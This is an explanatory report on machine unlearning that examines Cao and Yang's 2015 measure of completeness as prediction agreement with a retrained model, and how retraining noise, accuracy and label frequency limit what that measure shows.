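# Unlearning completeness as prediction agreement with a retrained model, and its limits

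## What is machine unlearning, and why is it checked against a retrained model?

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen training data from a machine learning model without retraining it from scratch. The term dates from 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang asked in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* how a system could forget a piece of data and everything computed from it. They called this chain of copies, statistics and models the data's lineage. An ordinary deletion request removes only the first part of the lineage, the stored record.

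### How a classifier keeps the effect of a deleted record

The simplest setting is a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each email *spam* or *legitimate*. To build one, a developer collects emails that people have already labelled and splits them into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs) until the outputs mostly match the given labels. The developer then tests the filter on the test set, which was not used in training. The filter's accuracy is the share of test emails it labels correctly.

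Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the label with the highest probability. The probability of each label is the model's confidence in it.

A very simple spam filter might check for a single word. In this example, ten emails in the training set contain the word "prize", and people have marked eight of them as spam and two as legitimate. The filter stores the counts 8 and 2. When a new email with "prize" arrives, the filter outputs *spam* with a confidence of 8/10, or 0.80. A shopkeeper whose advertisement was among the eight then asks the company to delete it. The company erases the email from its database, but the filter still stores the count 8.

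Removing a sample from a count only requires subtracting one. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image and language systems, keeps no such count. Its parameters, or weights, start at random values, and training adjusts them slightly after each small batch of data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why a single sample is so hard to remove. They knew of no efficient way to measure how far one sample had moved the weights. Training is also incremental, so each update builds on the ones before it and a sample from an early batch indirectly affects all later steps.

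An outsider can sometimes detect a sample's remaining influence on a model. Models often behave differently on samples from their training data than on new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given sample was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to make this guess from a classifier's confidences. They tested it on classifiers they had built from retail purchase records, and its median accuracy was 94% for those built with Google's commercial service and 74% for those built with Amazon's. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

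### Reasons for removal

Cao and Yang give privacy, security and usability as reasons to remove data from a model. Their privacy example comes from earlier research on a model for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker with the model and some of a patient's demographic details could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. A patient who learns of this may want her record removed from the model as well as from the hospital's files.

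Unlearning matters for security because attackers can slip harmful samples into training data, and an operator who finds those samples must also remove their effect on the model. PolyGraph, a system that generates signatures for detecting computer worms, stopped producing useful signatures when its training data contained carefully made fake network traffic. Such attacks also happen outside research. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on AI systems, describes attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails so that later malicious ones would get through.

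Cao and Yang illustrate usability as a reason for unlearning with an anecdote from their laboratory. A colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!". The colleague then kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search from his history.

These cases require different degrees of removal. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that after an attack, it may be enough to repair the lost accuracy. Someone who withdraws personal data wants it to contribute nothing to the model, and this stricter requirement has shaped the definitions of unlearning.

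### Original, unlearned and retrained models

The *original model* is trained on all the data. The *forget set* contains the training samples to remove, and the *retain set* contains the rest. The *retrained model* comes from running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and S the forget set, the original model is A(D) and the retrained model is A(D∖S). An unlearning method starts from the original model and tries to produce an *unlearned model* similar to A(D∖S), using less computation than retraining.

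Training is partly random, which makes it harder to say when a model is "like" a retrained one. A random seed is a number from which a computer generates its random choices, and in training it fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. A different seed gives slightly different weights from the same data. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) notes that even repeating training with the same starting weights and data order can give different final weights, because of tiny numerical differences in the computer's arithmetic. Such differences, which have nothing to do with the data, are retraining noise. A procedure A therefore yields a distribution of possible models, and a single retrained model is one draw from it.

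*Exact unlearning* methods produce the same distribution of models as retraining would. Subtracting the shopkeeper's email from the count is exact because a filter built without the email would also hold 7 and 2. Cao and Yang generalised this approach to algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. For neural networks, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete a sample, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. On a data set of purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost about 19 points, although starting from an already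 trained model reduced that loss considerably.

*Approximate unlearning* methods aim only to come close to the result of retraining. They change the original model's weights, for example by running the usual training step in reverse on the forget set. According to NIST, exact methods give stronger privacy but require more computation.

The word "unlearning" has since come to include other tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a language model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling the removal of specific samples *untraining* and keeping *unlearning* for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. A model retrained on the retain set is the right reference for the removal of specific samples, the problem Cao and Yang posed.

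### Why the retrained model is the reference

The retrained model is trained without the forget set, so its behavior on a forgotten sample comes from what it learned from other data. For this reason, Bourtoule and colleagues describe retraining as a certificate for the data's owner. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call the ideal of behaving identically to such a model "Retrain Equivalence" in their paper *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. As the title suggests, they don't assume that this ideal can be reached.

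A model that has successfully unlearned a sample may still classify it correctly, as Triantafillou and colleagues explain. If the forget set holds an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat, a model retrained without it will probably still output *cat*, because it had plenty of other cats to learn from. An unlearning method that forced an error on this photograph would move the model away from the retrained one. Successful removal does change the answer if the photograph was mislabelled as a chair, since a model can fit that label during training and output *chair*, but would not do so without the photograph in its training data. Unlearning has to remove only the extra effect of having trained on the sample, and it is hard to tell how large that effect was without a retrained model.

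### The cost of the reference

Retraining is simple to describe, but it often takes far too much computation to do on request. Cao and Yang give the example of Zozzle, which detects malicious JavaScript. With a large data set from Huawei, retraining Zozzle to remove one polluted sample took more than a day, during which the system would have stayed vulnerable. Their method took less than a second.

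Larger models cost much more to retrain. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, cite several weeks and millions of dollars for a modern deep learning model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. No company will repeat such a run because one person has withdrawn a document, and there can be many requests. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results under the European "right to be forgotten" ruling. Those were links, not training samples, but they give an idea of the demand. Retraining may also be impossible in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without pooling their data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*,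 note that the developer may have no access to the training set.

Checking unlearning against a retrained model requires having that model, which unlearning was meant to make unnecessary. Thudi and colleagues object that anyone who has the retrained model could use it instead of the unlearned one.

Researchers mostly get around this by retraining only in experiments, not in deployed systems. They choose models and data sets small enough to retrain, compare the results there, and treat a good match as evidence for the unlearning method. Even this can take a lot of computation. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models across two data sets for a preliminary experiment on deleting single samples. The evidence is also indirect, because the match is measured on forget sets the researchers chose, while a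 person who asks for deletion cares about one particular sample in one particular model. When Luo and colleagues tested 20 baselines on a small artificial task, only retraining from scratch worked for every possible deletion.

Other researchers look for checks that need no retrained model. Thudi and colleagues derived an estimate of how far an unlearned model's weights are from those of a retrained one, and in their experiments it correlated strongly with the true distance. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's behaviour still depends on the forgotten data. An evaluator can also run a membership inference attack on the unlearned model alone to see whether the attack still flags the forgotten sample as training data. But the attack makes mistakes. It may flag the sample for a retrained model too, in which case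 the same result for the unlearned model doesn't show that unlearning failed. Evaluators usually run the attack on a retrained model as well to learn what result to expect, so they still have to retrain.

### Three levels of comparison

Once the evaluator has a retrained model, they must decide whether to compare parameters, confidences or output labels. The one-word spam filter is small enough to show all three. Three imaginary unlearning methods, A, B and C, are each applied to the filter in an attempt to remove the shopkeeper's email, and the table gives the results for a new email that contains "prize".

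| Filter | Parameters (spam, legitimate) | Confidence in *spam* | Output label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 2 | 0.80 | spam |
| Retrained | 7, 2 | 0.78 | spam |
| Unlearned by method A | 7, 2 | 0.78 | spam |
| Unlearned by method B | 14, 4 | 0.78 | spam |
| Unlearned by method C | 1, 2 | 0.33 | legitimate |

Method A matches the retrained filter in parameters, confidence and label. Method B has different parameters, but its answers to such emails are identical to the retrained filter's, because 14/18 equals 7/9. Method C has removed far too much, and even its label differs. Equal parameters guarantee equal confidences, and equal confidences guarantee equal labels, but neither guarantee holds in reverse. For example, the original filter in the first row gives the same label as the retrained one, even though nothing has been removed from it.

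Xu and colleagues use three terms for these levels in their survey. Strong unlearning means closeness in the distribution of parameters, weak unlearning means closeness in the model's final activations (the values from which it derives its confidences), and consistency means identical labels. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly sort approximate methods into those designed to match the retrained model's parameters and those designed to match its behaviour.

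Comparing weights is the strictest test but not always the best one, because two neural networks trained on the same data can have different weights. A gap between an unlearned and a retrained network may therefore reflect only randomness in training. Confidences are closer to what users and attackers see, but not every system reveals them. Labels are available from almost any classifier and are easy to count, but comparing them misses any difference that doesn't change the final answer. Cao and Yang use labels, measuring completeness as the share of test inputs for which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction.

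## How did Cao and Yang define and measure completeness?

Cao and Yang judge unlearning by its timeliness, meaning its speed-up over retraining, and its completeness. They first define completeness as leaving none of a removed sample's effects in the model or in the choice of features (the input properties the model uses). They then restate this definition in terms of predictions.

### The ideal and the percentage

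Ideally, the unlearned system and the retrained system give the same prediction for every possible input. Cao and Yang conclude that nobody could then discover that the deleted data had ever been in the system, although that conclusion depends on how much an observer can see.

Nobody can try every possible email on two spam filters, so in practice completeness is the percentage of agreement on a test set. If U is the unlearned system, R the retrained system and x₁, …, xₙ the test inputs, then

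completeness = 100% × (number of inputs xᵢ with U(xᵢ) = R(xᵢ)) / n.

This formula does not use the true labels. If both filters let the same fraudulent email through, the email counts as agreement. If the unlearned filter catches a fraudulent email that the retrained filter misses, completeness falls. The aim is to reproduce the system that would have existed without the deleted data, including its mistakes.

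Cao and Yang note that the percentage depends on how representative the test set is, meaning how closely it resembles the inputs the system will receive in use. A filter tested only on English emails could score 100% and still classify French ones differently from the retrained filter. They also note that noise in retraining can make retrained systems disagree with one another. They count unlearning as complete if the unlearned system is consistent with any one of these systems, which is easier to achieve the more the retrained systems vary.

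### Completeness by subtraction

For some algorithms no test is necessary, because completeness follows from arithmetic. These algorithms use the training data only through a fixed number of sums. Let g₁, …, gₘ be functions that each turn a training sample and its label into a number, and let Gₖ be the total of gₖ over all training samples. The model is then

Learn(G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ),

where Learn stands for whatever computation turns the totals into a model. Cao and Yang call this the summation form. It comes from statistical query learning, an older theory in which an algorithm may ask for statistics about the data but may not look at single samples.

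To unlearn a sample, the system subtracts that sample's term gₖ from each total Gₖ and runs Learn again. The results are the same totals that retraining on the remaining samples would compute. Given the same totals, Learn returns the same model, so the unlearned and retrained systems agree on every possible input. The proof requires that the functions gₖ do not depend on the data, because otherwise removing a sample could change the functions as well as the totals. It also requires that Learn is deterministic.

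Cao and Yang work this out for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as if they occurred independently of each other. For an input with features F₁, …, Fₖ, it computes for each label L

P(L given F₁, …, Fₖ) = P(L) × P(F₁ given L) × … × P(Fₖ given L) / (P(F₁) × … × P(Fₖ))

and outputs the label with the highest value. Every probability on the right is one count divided by another. P(F₁ given L), for instance, is the number of training samples with feature F₁ and label L, divided by the number with label L.

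The one-word spam filter extends to this form. Suppose its training set contains 100 emails, 40 of them spam. As before, "prize" occurs in eight of the spam emails, and "free" occurs in 20. The shopkeeper's advertisement is one of the eight and does not contain "free". Unlearning the advertisement changes the numbers as follows.

| Quantity | Before | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All emails | 100 | 99 |
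| Spam emails | 40 | 39 |
| Spam emails with "prize" | 8 | 7 |
| Spam emails with "free" | 20 | 20 |
| P(spam) | 40/100 = 0.400 | 39/99 = 0.394 |
| P("prize" given spam) | 8/40 = 0.200 | 7/39 = 0.179 |
| P("free" given spam) | 20/40 = 0.500 | 20/39 = 0.513 |

The last row changes even though the advertisement did not contain "free", because there is now one fewer spam email to divide by. A developer who corrected only the probabilities for words in the deleted email would not get the retrained filter. Cao and Yang mistakenly leave the total number of samples unchanged when they update P(L), although it also falls by one. This error would scale the scores of all labels equally, so it would change the parameters but not the predictions.

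Subtraction can also undo a sample's effect on the choice of features. Zozzle, the JavaScript malware detector, scores each candidate feature with a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly the feature is associated with malicious code. The score depends on only four counts: how many malicious and benign samples contain the feature, and how many of each do not. After a deletion, the system updates these counts, drops any feature whose score has fallen below the threshold, and adds any whose score has risen above it.

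### Where the iterative case can fail

Many algorithms cannot fix their sums in advance because the sums depend on the algorithm's current state. These algorithms start from an initial state, compute sums, use them to update the state, and repeat until the state stops changing. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, works this way. Since a sample indirectly affects all later steps, subtracting it from the final sums alone does not undo its effect.

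For these algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the sample's contribution from the sums behind the final state and let the algorithm continue from there on the remaining data. This usually takes few steps, because the old state is nearly right for the remaining data. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a boundary around or between groups of samples, has a single end state, so unlearning and retraining both reach it and unlearning is complete. Other algorithms have several possible end states. Cao and Yang argue that unlearning is still complete if retraining could have started from the state left after the subtraction, since a retraining run from that state would take the same steps. This argument relies on their rule that agreement with any one retrained system is enough for completeness.

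The guarantee can fail if the algorithm's starting rule excludes that state, if the algorithm never converges, or if it converges to a state that no retraining run would reach. Cao and Yang expect such cases to be rare because iterative algorithms have to converge reliably in normal use.

A failure is nonetheless easy to construct with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Suppose the training data are 0, 4, 8 and 14, and the algorithm forms two groups, starting with centres at the smallest and largest numbers. It settles on {0, 4} and {8, 14}, with centres 2 and 11. Deleting the 0 by subtraction moves the lower centre to 4 and leaves the upper one at 11. Further iterations change nothing, so the unlearned groups are {4} and {8, 14}. Retraining on 4, 8 and 14 starts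 with centres at 4 and 14, groups the 8 with the 4, and settles on {4, 8} and {14}, with centres 6 and 14.

The boundary between the groups lies at 7.5 in the unlearned model and at 10 in the retrained one, so the models disagree on every input in between. If the test inputs were spread evenly from 4 to 14, completeness would be 75%. But if the algorithm drew its starting centres at random from the data, retraining could start from 4 and 8. That run would end with centres at 4 and 11, the same as the unlearned model's, so unlearning would count as complete.

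For a neural network, the corresponding starting point would be the weights of an already trained network, which random initialisation would almost never produce. The proof for naive Bayes therefore does not apply to the models used in most later unlearning research.

### Four systems and what the tests compared

Cao and Yang tested their approach on four existing systems and reported a completeness figure for each. The comparisons behind these figures differ.

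| System | Task | Basis of comparison | Reported completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | Recommending films | Recommendations and item similarities, against a retrained system | 100% |
| Zozzle | Detecting malicious JavaScript | Features, probabilities and detection rates, against the system before pollution | 100% |
| Facebook spam filter | Detecting spam posts | Individual predictions and detection rates, against the system before pollution | 99.4% |
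| PJScan | Detecting malicious PDF files | Detection rate, against the system before pollution | 100% |

For the three detectors, Cao and Yang trained the system on clean data, added polluting samples to the data and trained it again, then unlearned those samples. They call the clean system "original". In this report, the original model is the polluted system, because its training data include the samples to be removed, and the clean system serves as the retrained model.

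**LensKit** is an open-source recommender that computes how similar every two items are from users' ratings and suggests items similar to those a user has already rated. Cao and Yang rewrote the similarity formula in summation form and ran it on three sets of film ratings, the largest with ten million ratings from 72,000 users. They picked a rating at random, removed it once by unlearning and once by retraining, and compared every user's recommendations. They repeated this ten times, and the recommendations were always identical.

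The item similarities differed by less than one millionth, which Cao and Yang attribute to rounding error. This is better evidence than the matching recommendations, since removing one rating from 100,000 or more may not change any recommendation. The experiment follows the 2015 definition closely, with a real retrained system as the reference, although the outputs are lists of films rather than labels.

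The code for Zozzle, a detector of malicious scripts, is not public, so Cao and Yang used an independent re-implementation. They trained it on scripts from 10,000 popular websites and 142,350 malware samples from Huawei, keeping a tenth of the data for testing. To pollute it, they added malicious samples containing five features that no benign script had. The detector then gave these features heavy weight and the real signs of malware less. The share of malicious test scripts it caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Unlearning brought that share back to 93.1% and returned the share of benign scripts wrongly flagged to 0.5%.

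Besides equal detection rates, Cao and Yang found that the selected features and all the probabilities were the same as in the clean system. This match establishes completeness because equal parameters guarantee equal predictions. Equal detection rates alone would not establish it, because two detectors can catch the same number of scripts without catching the same ones.

The Facebook spam filter groups similar posts into clusters, then classifies each cluster with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the cluster's features. The data included 217,802 spam posts and 995,630 legitimate ones, and Cao and Yang again set aside a tenth for testing. To pollute the training data, they manipulated the average time between messages and the senders' number of social connections. Small amounts of pollution had little effect, but when polluted posts reached about 1.75% of the training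 data, they formed their own cluster and the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 17.6%.

The filter builds its tree with C4.5, an algorithm that cannot remove samples. Cao and Yang therefore gave the polluted tree to a different algorithm, VFDT, and had it learn the polluted samples again with the opposite labels. This brought detection back to 98.5%. The unlearned and clean filters gave the same result for 99.4% of the test samples. Of the four figures, this is the only percentage of matching predictions below 100%.

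Some or all of the missing 0.6% may come from a difference in algorithms rather than from pollution that unlearning failed to remove. One tree was built with C4.5 alone and the other with C4.5 followed by VFDT, and Cao and Yang note that the two algorithms build different trees even from the same data in the same order. If every test post counts as one sample, 0.6% is roughly 700 of 121,000 posts, too many to be due to sampling chance, but the experiment does not separate the effect of leftover pollution from that of the change of algorithm. A clean tree built with both algorithms would have been a better reference.

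PJScan learns from malicious PDF files only, using a one-class SVM, which draws a sphere around the training samples and flags any new file that falls inside it. Cao and Yang trained it on half of their 65 malicious files and tested it on the other half. Pollution reduced the detection rate from 81.5% to 46.2%, and unlearning restored it to 81.5%. They report this as 100% completeness, but they published only the detection rate, not a file-by-file comparison.

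Even if the two systems had agreed on all 32 test files, that would not show much. If the true disagreement rate were d, the chance of seeing no disagreement among 32 independently chosen files would be (1 − d)³², which stays above 5% until d reaches about 0.09. A perfect score is therefore compatible with the systems disagreeing on almost one file in eleven. The rate of 81.5% matches 53 out of 65 files but no whole number out of 32 or 33, which suggests that the calculation included the training files too. The stronger argument for PJScan is the analytical one that an SVM has a single end state, which both unlearning and retraining reach.

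### Why agreement is not accuracy

Detection rates are only a limited substitute for agreement. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Cao co-wrote, restates the 2015 measure correctly but then gives "test accuracy comparisons" as an example of it. Test accuracy comparisons and prediction agreement are related, but they can differ widely.

To see how, divide the test inputs into five groups and write each as a share of the whole:

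- both models are right (r);
- only the unlearned model is right (u);
- only the retrained model is right (v);
- both are wrong and give the same label (s);
- both are wrong and give different labels (w).

The disagreement rate is u + v + w. The accuracy gap is the difference between u and v, since the models share all their other correct answers. This difference cannot exceed u + v, so the accuracy gap is never larger than the disagreement rate. The unlearned model's error rate is v + s + w and the retrained model's is u + s + w. Together they make u + v + 2s + 2w, which is at least as large as the disagreement rate. Therefore

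accuracy gap ≤ disagreement rate ≤ sum of the two error rates.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the same limits, with the upper one capped at 100%.

Two models that are each 95% accurate on 10,000 images make 500 errors each. Their accuracy gap is zero, but their completeness depends on how those errors overlap. If they give the same wrong labels to the same images, they never disagree, and completeness is 100%. If they err on entirely different images, they disagree on 1,000, and completeness is 90%. If they err on the same images but always choose different wrong labels, they disagree on 500, and completeness is 95%.

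Real experiments show the same pattern. In *DeepObliviate*, He, Meng and colleagues (2021) proposed an unlearning method that saves the model at many points during training. To remove a sample, it restarts from the last save before that sample and stops retraining once the sample's effect on the weights has levelled off. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. When they removed one training image and used their loosest stopping rule, the unlearned model was 91.89% accurate and the retrained model 92.07%, a gap of 18 test images. But the two models agreed on only 96.22% of the test images, differing on 378. With the strictest stopping rule, the accuracy gap shrank to 3 images, but the models still disagreed on 95 images.

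Two very accurate models must agree on most inputs, however they were trained, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. For the Facebook spam filter, the published rates imply an accuracy of about 99.5% before pollution and 99.4% after unlearning, if the test posts contained the same share of spam as the whole data set. Any two filters with these accuracies agree on at least 98.9% of posts, so the reported agreement of 99.4% is only about 0.5 percentage points above the minimum.

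The figure still shows that unlearning changed the filter a lot. By the same calculation, the polluted filter was about 85% accurate, so it could have agreed with the clean one on at most about 86% of posts.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a correction for this effect. The correction rescales the observed disagreement so that 0 is the lowest value possible given the two error rates and 1 is the highest. The table shows the corrected disagreement for the spam filter and for two single-sample removals by He and colleagues, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, both with the loosest stopping rule.

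| Data | Agreement | Least possible disagreement | Greatest possible disagreement | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook spam | 99.4% | about 0.1% | about 1.1% | about 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.22% | 0.18% | 16.04% | 0.23 |
| ImageNet | 95.78% | 0.35% | 51.15% | 0.08 |

The order reverses. The spam filter has the highest agreement, but its disagreement is about half the maximum that the models' accuracies allow, while the ImageNet models, each wrong on about a quarter of the images, mostly make the same mistakes. The spam filter's value is rough because the published rates are rounded. Still, completeness percentages from different tasks are clearly not enough to rank unlearning methods without the models' accuracies.

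Agreement can also be high because one label is common. About 82% of the Facebook posts were legitimate, so two filters that each flagged the right share of posts as spam, but chose them independently of each other, would agree on about 70% of posts. Cohen's kappa, another measure in the same survey, corrects for this chance agreement. It is about 0.98 out of 1 for the spam filter, so chance agreement explains little of the 99.4%.

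### The measure under the name "consistency"

Later work often calls the 2015 measure consistency. He et al. define consistency as the fraction of test samples that get the same label from the unlearned and retrained models. They list accuracy, the resources that unlearning requires, and whether it can be verified as separate criteria.

In their survey, Mercuri and colleagues use this formula and credit it to DeepObliviate, although Cao and Yang had defined the same percentage six years earlier. They distinguish it from "effectiveness", their name for the accuracy gap. They also use "consistency" more broadly, for any measure of closeness to the retrained model, including parameter distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

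Mercuri and colleagues accept low label agreement if the unlearned model is about as accurate as the retrained one and there is good assurance that the deleted information is gone. They call that assurance certifiability and class it as a security guarantee, whereas they class consistency as a correctness guarantee. Under Cao and Yang's 2015 definition, by contrast, every differing answer reduces completeness.

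Xu and colleagues define consistency as identical labels, so a single mismatch in the evaluation set rules it out. They also repeat the claim that an attacker could infer nothing about the deleted data if all the labels matched. The spam filter, with 99.4% agreement, does not meet their definition, and neither does any CIFAR-10 result that He and colleagues report. A method tested on 32 files could pass more easily than one tested on 10,000 images, because a smaller set offers fewer chances for a mismatch. The percentage of matching labels at least shows how large the mismatch is.

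Some later work still uses the older name, completeness. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) defines it as equivalence between the unlearned and retrained models, and distinguishes equivalence of parameters from equivalence of behaviour. Cao and Yang's measure corresponds only to the second. *SUPREME* (2026), a software framework for evaluating unlearning on images, reports completeness as the share of samples on which the two models agree, whether or not they are correct. An evaluator can apply its formula to any data set, including the forget set, whose samples would not appear in a representative test set.

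## How often do two models retrained on the same data agree?

Two models retrained on the same data with a deterministic algorithm such as naive Bayes agree on every input, so a completeness score below 100% means that unlearning failed to reproduce retraining. But retraining noise makes two retrained neural networks disagree on some inputs, even though neither has seen the forget set. Their agreement rate is the score that a second retraining would get, and a completeness percentage is hard to interpret without it.

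### Disagreement is about as large as test error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, measured how often two image classifiers trained on the same data agree. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and settings on the same images, varying only the randomness in training. Some pairs started from different weights, while others started from the same weights but received the images in a different order. They then counted the test images that the two networks in each pair labelled differently.

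For two networks with the same error rate e, the limits given earlier allow any disagreement rate from 0 to 2e. In practice it was close to e, meaning that two runs disagreed with each other about as often as one run was wrong. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported the same pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate data sets, where it is less surprising.

The table gives the averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

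| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Replacing every training image with a different one raised disagreement only from about 30% to about 35%. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even when the training data was the same, so the effect of a small forget set would be hard to detect.

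The pattern also held for photographs of house numbers, for a data set with 100 classes, and for networks that were trained on only 2,000 images and were wrong more than half the time. For pairs trained on the same data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

### Why the two rates are similar

The explanation that Jiang and colleagues give depends on calibration. Suppose a developer trains the same network many times with different seeds and shows every version the same input. Let p₁, …, pₖ be the shares of runs that output each of the k possible labels. Two independent runs both output the first label with probability p₁², both output the second with probability p₂², and so on. Therefore

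expected disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²).

If 80% of runs output *cat* and 20% output *dog*, the expected disagreement is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32.

The error rate also depends on the true label. The runs are calibrated if the share of runs that output each label matches how often that label is correct. For example, of all the images that 80% of runs label *cat* and 20% label *dog*, 80% would show cats and 20% dogs. On these images, a run is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and wrong with probability 0.32, which is also the probability that two runs disagree. The two probabilities match because the true label in a calibrated group behaves like the output of one more run. Averaging over all inputs gives the equality between disagreement and test error.

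Jiang and colleagues found that groups of 100 networks were roughly calibrated, but they did not explain why. Two networks trained on the same data disagree with each other slightly less often than each one makes an error, which is consistent with the networks agreeing somewhat more often than they would if the group were perfectly calibrated.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof of Jiang and colleagues' result. They also objected to the proposal to use disagreement to estimate accuracy without labels. The estimate is reliable only if the runs are calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires labels, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

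Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but takes its images partly from different sources. Calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the proposed calibration measures do not fully explain this relationship.

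This criticism matters less for unlearning than for estimating accuracy. An evaluator with two retrained models can count their disagreements without labels or assumptions about calibration. The equality is mainly useful for interpreting published results that report accuracy for only one retrained model.

### The highest score to expect

A classifier with 72% test accuracy has an error rate of 28%. If the error rate is between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, two retrained versions disagree on between 21.5% and 28% of test inputs. A second retrained model would therefore score roughly 72 to 78% on completeness. An unlearned model that scores 75% may have no shortfall, although its score could be misread as meaning that a quarter of the work is undone.

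The same estimate casts doubt on some very high scores. In He and colleagues' DeepObliviate experiments, the retrained CIFAR-10 model was 92.07% accurate, so a model retrained with a new seed should agree with it on about 92 to 94% of images. The unlearned models agreed with it on 96 to 99%, probably because they shared more with it than training data. DeepObliviate restarts from a saved checkpoint of the original model. If the retrained model used the same starting weights and data order as the original, the two would be identical up to the point where the removed image first appeared. Part of the high agreement would then come from these shared random choices rather than from successful removal.

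Accuracy shows little of the variation between retrained models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. These differences were mostly due to chance in how each run did on the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

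Jordan also found that a network's errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

This near-independence lets us estimate how often the runs disagreed. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If errors are independent, the variance of the number of mistakes is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images. Under this assumption, Jordan calculated a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, or 14.5 of the 10,000 test images, so the sum is 14.5², or about 210. The chance that exactly one of two runs is right on image i is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), which adds up to about 420 images.

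The number of correct answers typically differs by about 20 between two runs, but on about 420 images one run is right and the other is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore at least 4.2%, and slightly higher if the runs sometimes give different wrong labels for the same image. This agrees well with the 4.3 to 5.6% that the ratio from Jiang and colleagues implies for a network with a 5.6% error rate.

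### The original model can agree better than a retrained one

Knowing the level of retraining noise only partly fixes the measure. Prediction agreement with a retrained model is highest for a model that gives, for each input, the label retrained models give most often, rather than for a model that behaves like a retrained one.

Suppose an input has two possible labels, and models retrained without the forget set classify it correctly for 60% of seeds. The forget set contained similar samples, so models trained on all the data classify it correctly for 90% of seeds. Two models agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement with a retrained model is as follows.

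| Model compared with a retrained model | How often it is right | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% |
| Original model | 90% | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.0 × 0.4 = 60% |

On this input, the original model scores higher than a retrained model, although nothing has been removed from it. An unlearning method that made the original model behave exactly as if it had never seen the forget set would lower the model's score from 58% to 52%.

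For any input, a model that outputs the retrained models' most common label agrees with a random retrained model at least as often as two retrained models agree with each other. Its agreement rate is the largest of p₁, …, pₖ, the shares of retrained models that output each label. Two retrained models agree with probability p₁² + … + pₖ². This is an average of the shares, each weighted by itself, so it cannot exceed the largest share. Kirsch and Gal do the same arithmetic for a model that gives two labels probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If these probabilities are correct, drawing labels at random in those proportions is right 68% of the time, while always choosing the more likely label is right 80% of the time.

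Inputs like the one in the table do occur. The CIFAR-10 image that 60.7% of Jordan's runs classified correctly is almost the same case, except that it has ten possible labels instead of two. The problem disappears on most images because nearly all runs agree on them.

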